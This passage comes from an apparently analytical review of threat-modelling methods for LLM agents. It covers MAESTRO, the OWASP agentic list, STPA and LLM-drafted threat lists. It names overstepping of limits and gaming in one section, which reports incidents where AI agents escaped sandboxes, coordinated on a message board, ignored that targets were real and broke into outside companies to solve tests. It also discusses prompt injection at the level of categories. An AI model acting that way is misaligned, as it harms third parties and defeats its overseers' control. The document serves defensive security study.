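*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, a program that uses MAESTRO's layers to look for threats in source code. Leath and Huang ran it on an agent that could execute commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the threats were only of medium severity, and each was a point where data passed between components without a check. Together, they left data unchecked all the way from the user to the database,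 so a successful injection could give an attacker control of the command line and a way to send data out.

Here the layers helped reveal a combination, because the program followed the data from input to model to tool. How reliably it does so is unknown, since Leath and Huang are describing their own program and had no independent list of the agent's threats from which to calculate coverage or precision. They also report that every agent with tool access has critical findings. That may well be true, but a warning that applies to every agent doesn't help a team choose between two designs. The program produced 204 recommendations for another, moderately complex agent.

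TITO needs code, so a team that has only use cases cannot use it yet. It is most useful in maintenance because it can compare a proposed change with the existing code and report only the threats that the change introduces, for example when a developer gives the agent a new tool.

### A list of ten agent risks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes "top ten" lists of risks. In December 2025 it released one for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the list as the work of hundreds of contributors and names an incident or exploit for six of the entries.

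| Risk | What goes wrong | Case named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked or inherited credentials take the agent beyond its intended scope | – |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP |
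| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | – |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated processes | – |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | – |
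| Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own initiative | Replit |

A team can use the list as a checklist by asking whether each threat could happen in its own system. The shop's team would recognise the first two at once and cross out communication between agents, because the shop has only one agent. The ninth threat would become relevant if employees had to approve messages.

The entries describe mechanisms. They assume that somebody wants to hijack the agent but don't identify who or why, and the last entry doesn't require an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises tool misuse as the result of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and only poisoned inputs imply an adversary. The list also has no steps of its own for analysing a system. MAESTRO's *Overview* presents the layers as a complement to OWASP's catalogue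 of agent threats, which suggests using the catalogue to identify threats and the layers to decide where to look for them.

### Assets, prompts and adversaries

Microsoft orders the questions differently. Teams first identify what they want to protect, then examine how the system actually works, and consider adversaries last.

The second stage includes what Microsoft calls the prompt assembly pipeline, the software that gathers standing instructions, user messages, memory and retrieved documents into the text that the model reads. Microsoft treats it as a security boundary in its own right because assumptions about trust accumulate there unnoticed. Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

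For the support agent, the team would list everything that enters the model's context during a run and who supplied it. The list would include the email tool's confirmations and error messages, so the team would have to ask who writes the error messages. By answering that, the team could have found the route through a customer's mail server before a tester did.

Microsoft then asks who the adversary is, what they are trying to achieve and how the system could help them, "intentionally or not". Of these four approaches, only Microsoft's explicitly covers actors and motives, but Microsoft doesn't explain how to derive them. A team that can't think of an adversary would also need personas, Security Cards or a table of channels and tools. Microsoft doesn't report how many threats teams find with this guidance.

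### Three methods on a company's email system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, do provide a measurement, though with other methods. They worked with a small or medium-sized company whose system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for each customer. The system's data flow diagram has 10 processes (three with LLM components), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The description doesn't mention the models choosing tools freely, so the system is closer to a fixed workflow than to the shop's agent.

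The researchers searched the literature in June 2025 and reduced 337 papers to eight. They wanted methods that were suitable for generative AI and had already gone through a case study. Too few met both conditions, so they relaxed the second and chose three:

- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** has predefined categories of attack on datasets, models and inputs.
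- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool. It adds prompts, pre-trained models and other AI assets to the data flow diagram, and takes threats from public collections, including MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

According to the study, the AI-as-a-Service framework and ThreatFinderAI explicitly account for potential threat actors. The study doesn't explain whether the two methods derive these actors from the system or supply a predefined set.

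The researchers applied all three methods themselves. They compared the methods only on four processes that use generative AI and on the data flowing in and out of those processes. The processes handle PDFs, validated emails, customer records and finished reports. The researchers then assigned the threats to categories in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, an older list than the one for agents. For each method and category, the table shows the number of processes and data flows for which the method produced a threat.

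| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | – | – |
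| System prompt leakage | – | – | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | – | – | – |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| **Applicable categories covered** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

The three methods therefore cover 33, 44 and 44 per cent of the nine applicable categories. Merging lists might have helped the SEI's teams, but merging the lists from these three methods would still give 44 per cent, because ThreatFinderAI already covers every category that the other two cover, and all three miss the same five.

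Prompt injection is missing from the first column partly because of how the researchers assigned threats. The AI-as-a-Service framework does include "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates an external input to change the model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. This is close to a description of prompt injection, but the researchers left a category empty when the match wasn't clear enough. A more generous judge might have given this framework 4 of 9 too. The results contain no comparable entry for excessive agency or the supply chain.

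An empty cell also doesn't prove that the method missed a real weakness, because the researchers decided which categories were relevant without attacking the system or showing that any component had too many permissions. The study therefore measures how much of a list the methods reproduce for this system. It doesn't report precision or working hours.

Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods on a six-point scale after reading a report with the results. They hadn't applied any of the methods, so they could only estimate the effort required. ThreatFinderAI received the highest average on all seven questions, including the one about effort. The report included the OWASP coverage results, so the ratings aren't independent of the table.

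The practitioners rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats, although it covered fewer categories and missed prompt injection, one of the threats they considered most valuable. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn seemed less relevant because a third of it concerns attacks on models, and the company buys its models from others. All three methods did worst on threats that arise from the interaction of people and technology. The two with explicit threat actors did slightly better on these, perhaps because actors help people think about who might exploit a weakness. The study had only seven raters and one system, so this is at most weak evidence for deriving actors.

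### Why a list can miss a combination

Suppose an analyst checks the shop's agent for prompt injection. She asks whether the model reads untrusted input. It does, so she records the threat. She needs to know little about the shop, because she took the idea from the list and would reach the same answer for almost any agent that reads email.

The contractor's attack depends on three facts about this shop: contractors can edit the wiki, the record tool opens any account, and the email tool accepts any address. An analyst who checks these facts separately may find no problem, and the people who compiled the list couldn't tell her to check them together because they have never seen the shop.

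None of the three methods identified excessive agency, even though it was on the OWASP list. This may be because what counts as excessive depends on the task rather than on any single component. It is reasonable to let an agent choose its recipients freely if it writes to new business contacts, but not if it answers existing customers. A basic data flow diagram shows that a process sends email, but not which addresses the tool accepts or which ones the job requires.

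According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the analysts had no place to record supply-chain components such as third-party libraries, because none of the methods had catalogue entries or diagram symbols for them.

A list can include combinations. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is one, and a team can check for it in a minute. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes another as a rule that a tool for reading web pages should not be able to make an email tool send out private data. According to the survey, many agent failures emerge only after several tool calls. But somebody has to discover a combination before it can be listed, and the team still has to compare it with its own permissions.

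In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) therefore use known threats to analyze one particular installation. They start with the possible damage to each asset and use attack trees to work out how likely it is in the given architecture. In their case study of a personal assistant built with the agent software OpenClaw, they estimate how much network restrictions and fewer permissions would limit the damage from a successful injection. Their calculation thus includes permissions, which can get little attention in a checklist.

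*ACaM* (2026) uses a more automated method, which reconstructs chains of threats by modeling what an agent can do, and applies it to 43 real agents. In one of its two threat models, the attacker has no access to the code or the installation and works only through public channels, such as prompts, uploaded files and outside data that the agent fetches. The shop's contractor would fall outside this model because he writes to an internal wiki. Even a good analysis of capabilities can therefore miss a threat if it assumes the wrong attacker.

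### What a catalogue spares a team

Without a catalogue, many teams would never think of the contractor's attack. One of the developers in the small-company study called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and said of data leaking through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". If nobody on a team knows that a model may obey a sentence planted in a wiki page, the team can describe a contractor's resentment and need for money in detail and still miss the attack.

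Gathering this knowledge independently takes a lot of work. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) narrowed 2,217 references on language model security to 198 that proposed attacks or defences. A small company will not repeat that search for every product. The developers in the study asked for templates, checklists, a short training session and a connection to their ticket system, all of which are easier to provide for a fixed list than for an open-ended discussion of attackers.

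This is a strong argument for using a catalogue, but only for general knowledge about attacks. The shop's own staff are better placed than outside experts to say who can edit the wiki, what a contractor might want and which records the agent needs. The team can take the attacker's motive and position from a persona and the means of attack from the catalogue. It then has to examine its own tools and permissions to find out what the attack would achieve.

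### Scoring against a catalogue

Comparing methods against a public list is convenient, but it favours methods that draw on the same list. ThreatFinderAI takes some of its threats from the OWASP AI Exchange, and OWASP also publishes the Top 10 on which the study scored it. This can't have given ThreatFinderAI a decisive advantage, since ADMIn covered the same number of categories. STRIDE-AI would have a much greater advantage, because its software includes a checklist drawn from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications itself. MAESTRO is connected to that list through Huang, who was a core contributor to it.

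A team could even score 9 of 9 by copying the headings without looking at the system. The shop's team would score 4 of 9 if the same categories applied, because its misusers and its long misuse case involve prompt injection, information disclosure, the supply chain and excessive agency. The tester's discovery about the mail server led the team to change the design, but it would not raise the score because it is another form of prompt injection. A fairer standard would be a list of attacks that someone had carried out on the system itself and that the developers of the methods had never seen.

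The list also changes. OWASP (2026) announced that the latest edition of its LLM list draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, excessive agency third and the supply chain fourth. Excessive agency was sixth in the edition that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used. Two of the new top four are among the categories that no method covered, but the new order would not change the count of 4 out of 9, because the count treats all categories as equally important.

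The order also doesn't measure risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on the number of incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but it's also possible that many injections go unnoticed or that practitioners overestimate the danger. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency.

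## What if no attacker intends the harm?

The shop's team followed Schneider's rule, which is usually to dismiss a threat if nobody can name a persona who would want it. But an LLM agent can cause harm while doing the job it was given, even with no misuser and no planted text.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the everyday example of a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment to have a sexually transmitted disease treated, and it clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues. This still counts as a misuse case because it harms the user. But an analyst who starts from motives has no reason to look for it, because nobody intended it.

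### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to work together. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data.

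OpenAI names cheating and a reluctance to give up as two of the main causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but some had read in the test's public code that a second check examined how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so continuing the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

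Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs and describes six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website's domain, and the model attacked the real company. In another, software that the model published ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted.

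Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Fortune (2026) reports a similar statement from OpenAI and quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both developers have an interest in this interpretation, but Hugging Face was the victim, so its employee had less obvious reason to favor it.

Still, not all of this was accidental. Several OpenAI agents noted in their reasoning that an attack was probably unauthorised. Some carried on, while others refused to take part. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but did not stop, whereas a newer research model did. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure, and was arranging an independent review when it published the report.

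The OpenAI incident also involved a kind of untrusted input. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The second agent had no authority to approve the action, but no outsider had planted the message.

These incidents don't show how often a support agent will exceed its task, because the developers had told the models to break into something and had switched off many of the usual protections. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold.

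### Starting from losses

Engineers in fields such as aviation use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method that does not assume an attacker. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended.

One example comes from car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had protected its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device disabled the rental cars on the ferries because the ferries moved them with their engines off. The cars could not be driven off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed, and nobody had wanted to block the ferries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which can operate exactly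 as trained and still create a hazard.

The method has five main elements:

1. Losses. The analysts list the stakeholders and ask what each of them values. They turn each value into a loss, such as an injury or a leak of sensitive information.
2. Hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that carries it to a city is not, because the designers have no control over the wind.
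3. Control structure. The analysts draw who controls what. A controller, which can be a person or a piece of software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback. It chooses its commands using a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process.
4. Unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could create a hazard. They have to state the circumstances, since engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe.
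5. Constraints. The analysts turn each unsafe action into a rule for the controller. They then work out what could cause the controller to break the rule, such as missing feedback or a process model that doesn't match reality.

### The derivation for one tool call

Doshi and colleagues adapt this procedure to their calendar agent. The stakeholders are the user, who values privacy, and the other people attending an event, who value timely news. Losses therefore include a leak of private information and a late notification. The analysts then look for behaviour that could lead to these losses, such as putting private details in an email.

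This gives two requirements. Notifications may contain only essential event details, and must not include personal reasons for a change unless the user has explicitly authorised it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

The table applies Leveson and Thomas's four categories of unsafe action to this agent's email tool. The entries are invented, and Doshi and colleagues do not list unsafe actions in these categories for the agent.

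| How the action can be unsafe | Example for sending email | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not take it | The agent moves a meeting without telling one of the attendees | Every attendee gets an email after every change |
| The agent takes it | The agent tells Bob about the medical appointment | No email contains data that is private to the recipient's exclusion |
| The agent takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent announces a new time before the calendar has accepted the change | The email directly follows a successful change |
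| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | Not applicable, because sending a single email has no duration | – |

The first row describes a harmful omission, which is easy to overlook in a search for attacks. A team concerned only about leaks could remove the email tool, but Bob would then turn up at the wrong time.

Doshi and colleagues turn their two requirements into rules that software can check. By default, only an event's attendees may see its details, and every email must exclude data that its recipient isn't allowed to see. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its details can't go into an email to him, and the software doesn't have to work out that the title is embarrassing. The second rule requires the agent to send one email to every attendee after each change.

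Separate software would check each tool call before it takes effect, so enforcing the rules would not depend on the model following them. The software could block, require or allow a call, or ask the user to confirm it. It would need labels showing which data are private, which sources are trustworthy and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose adding these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

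Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the protocol. An automated search quickly found sequences of tool calls that leaked private data when the rules were absent. With the rules in place, the search checked every sequence up to a set length and found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This result depends on correct labels and applies to a model of the system, not a running agent. They have not yet measured how many risky interactions their process covers.

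The rules apply whether the model has made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. The shop's restriction on recipients also applies in both cases, although the team derived it from the contractor. Asking when a normally useful email would be harmful can also uncover excessive agency, which all three methods in the small-company study missed.

### The agent as a misuser

A team that already uses personas could add the agent to its list of misusers. The usual procedures would not add it. McDermott and Fox add a malicious counterpart for each ordinary actor, but actors are outside the system, and the agent is part of it. The team therefore has to redraw the boundary so that the system consists of the tools and data, and the agent is an actor that uses them. The agent then resembles one of Røstad's insiders, with legitimate access and a motive of its own, such as completing its task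 by any means.

Applying this persona to OpenAI's evaluation would have raised useful questions. Where could an agent find the answers without solving the tasks? What lies between the agent and those answers? What will it do if a task is impossible? The last question would have drawn attention to the 198 unsolved tasks. OpenAI now wants to train its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in such cases.

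In Anthropic's evaluation, the team might have asked what the model would attack if it couldn't reach its intended target. Two of the three incidents began when a model couldn't reach its target. But considering the persona's motive would not have led the team to check whether the machines were really offline, and the models attacked real companies largely because the prompt contained false information.

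The persona helps even less with the calendar agent, because the agent gains nothing by telling Bob about the appointment. The analysts could invent an agent that likes to gossip, but they would have to think of the leak first.

The team may also remove the persona as implausible. Before July 2026, a team using the hybrid method might have pruned "the agent breaks into another company to do better in a test". If the team keeps the persona, it may expect all agents to behave alike, although agents built on the same model reacted to the message board in very different ways.

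### Hazard analysis beside misuse cases

Alternatively, a team can keep misuse cases for human attackers and use STPA for harm that nobody intends. In both evaluations, one of the agent's control actions was connecting to another machine. This is unsafe when the machine belongs to someone outside the exercise, so the constraint is that the agent may connect only to machines in the exercise. The team would then have to ask how the agent can tell which machines these are, and what stops it if it gets this wrong. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had been clear about which systems were in scope.

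The search for causes would also have led analysts to the models' beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 correctly noted that publishing its software would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that everything was a simulation. Leveson and Thomas list this kind of error, in which a controller receives correct information but misinterprets it, as a cause of unsafe actions.

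A controller can also be a person. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the four categories to an engineer who can shut down a model. The engineer may fail to shut down a model that no longer responds, shut down one that is working normally, or shut one down too early or too late. The fourth category doesn't apply, because a shutdown has no duration.

The question about acting too late would have been important for OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and evaluations resumed after repairs. OpenAI began to stop the runs on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Analysts studying the control structure would have asked who has to learn that the isolation has failed, and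 how they would find out before the next run. Anthropic could have asked how its staff would find out that a machine was online without relying on a partner's description.

STPA also treats safeguards differently from STRIDE. Analysts using STRIDE could have discarded an attack on an outside company by assuming the test machines were isolated. Leveson and Thomas require analysts to keep an unsafe action in the analysis even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

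These questions are easy to write now that the answers are public. In June 2026, a team might have filled in the same tables without imagining that its agents would attack another company, or that a stranger's security scanner would run software from a test. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, which guarantees that every unsafe action has a place in the table, but the analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe.

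A fairer test would give the plans for an evaluation to analysts who don't know what went wrong. Leveson and Thomas report comparisons of this kind in which only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. That is encouraging, but their handbook gives no details, and the comparisons were with older hazard analysis methods, such as fault trees, not with misuse cases.

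The handbook also describes STPA as much cheaper than those older methods, but an STPA analysis can still produce a lot of material. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model tool that creates one entry for every combination of controller, action and category. The tool's draft analyses contained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The shop's agent has four tools, so the four categories give 16 combinations before the team considers any human controllers, and a single combination may contain several unsafe actions.

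One of those combinations concerns issuing a refund at the wrong time. Suppose the payment system accepts a €40 refund but its confirmation arrives late. The agent concludes that the refund has failed and issues it again, so the customer receives €80 even though nobody has lied or planted a message. To prevent this, the tool must refuse a second refund for the same claim. This constraint would also stop an attacker who tried to make the agent repeat a payment.

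STPA would not replace the shop's misuse cases. Leveson and Thomas bring in attackers near the end, as another possible cause of false information or a blocked command. Analysts could conclude that someone might tamper with a wiki page, but STPA has no step for identifying who can edit it or what that person would gain. So they would have little reason to consider that the contractor might later restore the original page to hide the edit.

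The team can use the same list of stakeholders and tools for both analyses. If time is short, it could begin with the tools that send or change something. In the shop, these are the email and refund tools, which account for eight of the 16 combinations.

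## Can language models do the elicitation more cheaply?

STRIDE and STPA both require analysts to work through a table cell by cell, and a language model can draft an entry for every cell from a single prompt. Models can also write up threats quickly, a task that took about half the time of the students who analysed the newspaper's publishing system. But somebody still has to decide which drafts describe a real threat to the system being analysed.

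### From a description to a reviewed list

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. People prepare the input, which is a description of the system, a diagram or both.
2. One or more models propose threats, requirements or test cases in a fixed format.
3. People or another model merge the duplicates.
4. People review the remaining entries, discard the wrong ones and complete the vague ones.

The models save labour in step 2, and sometimes in step 3. Step 4 may take longer than it would after a workshop, because colleagues have usually considered whether a threat makes sense before proposing it. With a model's list, the reviewer has to do that for every entry.

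*Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (Takaronis, Kollarou et al., 2026) goes through all four steps for a cyber range, a closed environment where people practise attacks and defences. A cyber range is conventional software, not an LLM agent. The researchers did much of the thinking before they involved a model, using the literature to derive seven security objectives and the needs of eight groups of stakeholders, such as learners, auditors and cloud providers. They then gave these and a description of the architecture to five models, querying each once.

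GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonar each returned 20 requirements, Kimi K2.5 returned 14 and Grok 4.1 returned 10. The researchers merged these 84 candidates by hand into 27 requirements. All five models proposed the core measures, such as encryption, authentication and monitoring. Nine of the 27 requirements came from only one model, and Gemini and Sonar supplied eight of those nine. Using several models therefore produced requirements that any single model would have missed, much as adding a second group of people would, but the researchers had to read about three candidates for every requirement in the final list.

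Merging also involves judgement. Kimi proposed a requirement on availability, but Takaronis and colleagues dropped it because none of their seven objectives covered availability. The objectives may have been incomplete, since a training platform needs to stay available during an exercise. The researchers decided against using a model for merging because it would have been harder to see how the duplicates had been combined.

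Five security experts then rated each of the 27 requirements, giving 135 ratings per criterion. They judged the requirements necessary in 98.5 per cent of the ratings, clear in 87.4 per cent, complete in 85.2 per cent and feasible in 78.5 per cent, but testable in only 44.4 per cent.

The high score for necessity is weak evidence of the models' ability, since few experts would call encryption unnecessary and the researchers had already cleaned up the list. The experts also had no reference list to show what was missing. Takaronis and colleagues consider the set reasonably complete because it covers their objectives and stakeholder needs, but they had prompted the models to derive every requirement from those objectives and needs.

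The low score for testability is more informative. One requirement is that all users and services operate with the least privilege they need, so a tester must first work out what each of them needs. The rule that the support agent's record tool may open only the account matching the incoming email is specific enough to check in a minute. The models may not be the only cause of the low score. They had generated a way to verify each requirement, but during the merge the researchers replaced some specific methods, such as isolation testing, with broader ones, such as a configuration review.

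### A tool that reads agent diagrams

*ASTRIDE* (December 2025), designed for agents, automates both proposing and merging threats. It adds a category, "AI agent-specific attacks", which includes prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning. Three vision-language models, which process images as well as text, each examine a diagram of the agent and propose threats, giving each a severity and a remedy. A fourth model, gpt-oss, combines their proposals into one list.

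The developers fine-tuned the vision-language models, or trained them further, on about 1,200 automatically generated examples, each with a diagram and a list of its threats. This training took only 27 minutes.

To evaluate the fine-tuned models, the developers tracked the loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. During training it fell quickly and then levelled off, but it stayed higher on examples outside the training set, which the developers interpret as a sign of overfitting. They also compared a few outputs from before and after training. One model had reported only prompt injection in the component that processes prompts, but after training it also reported context poisoning in the reasoning component and unsafe calls in the component that runs the tools.

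This shows that the model learned to connect component types with threat types. The same three findings would be plausible for almost any agent with tools, so they don't show that the system could find a dangerous combination like the one in the shop. The developers set aside about 200 records, a sixth of the total, for testing, but they report neither precision nor recall. Even a good score would mainly have shown agreement with the program that generated the labels. They evaluated gpt-oss separately by comparing its combined list for a diagram with the other models' individual proposals. That comparison shows how gpt-oss merged the proposals, but not whether the combined list is right. The developers conclude that *ASTRIDE* improves accuracy and reduces dependence on experts, but they don't measure how long an expert needs to check the results.

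### Test cases from an architecture

*Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (Jafari, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the generated test cases were correct, again for conventional software. An abstract penetration test case specifies a threat, a weakness, the component where the attack begins and the asset it reaches, but no particular exploit.

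In one of their examples, an outside technician at a factory is allowed to read a machine's logs only after the machine has failed. A model suggested that the system might check the technician's role but not the machine's state. A tester can check for this by requesting the logs of a machine that is running normally. The result resembles a misuse case that starts from a normal function, though it doesn't identify a misuser or a motive.

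The researchers asked two models for one test case on each of five weaknesses in three systems, with zero, one and several examples in the prompt. They counted a test case as correct if it had the right format, referred only to existing components and matched the weakness, and as useful if it gave architects or testers reasonable guidance.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no example | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
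| GPT-5.2, one example | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2, several examples | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no example | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one example | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, several examples | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| **All six set-ups** | **60 of 90 (67%)** | **70 of 90 (78%)** |

The abstract reports the best results, up to 93 per cent usefulness and 86 per cent correctness, both from Gemini with one example. With several examples, Gemini's correctness fell to 40 per cent. A team can't know in advance which prompt will suit its system, so the bottom row, where a third of the test cases are incorrect, is a better basis for planning.

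The models sometimes invented components despite instructions not to. A program could catch these errors by comparing component names with the architecture, but only a reader who understands the system would catch others. For example, one test case for missing authorisation mentioned unchecked "sensitive operations" without specifying them, and omitted the obvious risk that someone would read the logs.

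The grading was not independent. The graders were practitioners involved in the study, and for part of the evaluation they reviewed grades proposed by GPT-5.2, which had also written half of the test cases. The task was also narrow. The prompt named the five weaknesses the models had to look for, out of 224 in the catalogue, and all five concern access control. Jafari and colleagues plan to add models of the attacker, which they expect will make the test cases more precise.

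### Harm to whom?

An analyst also has to decide from whose point of view a threat matters. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. In one of these threats, an attacker obtains sensitive information about users by impersonating the component that phones register with. The reference answer is information disclosure, because the user is the one harmed. Every model included spoofing in its answers under all four prompting methods, and many of the answers left out information disclosure.

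AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models took the perspective of the network component instead of the user. But under STRIDE, posing as another component is spoofing, and the prompt contained only the threat's name, so the models weren't told whose perspective to take. The researchers acknowledge that their reference classification may not be the only valid one. The practical lesson is to tell the model which stakeholder to consider. The misuse case template has a field for this, though the study didn't test whether including it helps.

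The models also tended to identify only the first consequence of an attack. They classified eavesdropping on an internal connection as information disclosure, but rarely added that the attacker could use the information for spoofing and tampering, which the relevant standards also list. A similar tendency would be a serious weakness when analysing threats to agents, because opening the wrong record is often harmless until the agent sends an email.

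Average accuracy rose from 63 per cent, with neither examples nor internet search, to 71 per cent with both. These scores are modest, because a program that always answered "no" would have scored 61 per cent and found nothing. Each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions, six for each threat, and the reference answer was "no" in 22 of them. Some of the improvement came from an example in the prompt that closely resembled one of the six threats and had the same answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

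Batista's master's thesis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (2025), set a more realistic task. It used STRIDE GPT, a tool that generates a list of threats from a description of an application. Batista analysed one conventional web-based application by hand, then compared the output of three models under four prompts with this reference analysis. One prompt gave the models examples of generic threats to avoid, so that they would write about the application itself. Another told them to work through the analysis step by step. Combining the two worked best in most STRIDE categories, but no combination of model and prompt came consistently close to the reference in all of them.

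Another model did most of the scoring, rating each output from 1 to 5 for features such as plausibility and coverage of attack methods. This saves labour, but the scores depend on the judging model and on a single reference analysis. The newer models gave more detail than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so better models will probably reduce some of these shortcomings.

### Can reviewers tell which threats are real?

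If a third of the candidates are wrong, the approach depends on reviewers to catch them. A team could also ask a model to help with the review. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) tested this in a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student judged 20 threats, ten real and ten bogus, to two conventional software systems. In one bogus threat, an attacker without any privileges submitted code to a repository whose protection rules would have prevented it.

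All students received a description of each system. Some also had a data flow diagram, advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo, or both. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Additional material | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
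| Diagram and model advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with model advice recognised more of the real threats but also accepted more of the bogus ones. Those with advice alone made about as many correct decisions as those with no extra material. Those with both advice and the other material got little more than half of their decisions right, which is close to guessing. All 21 students with access to the model accepted its first answer. Only 2 of them had any practical experience in security, and an experienced reviewer might have questioned that answer.

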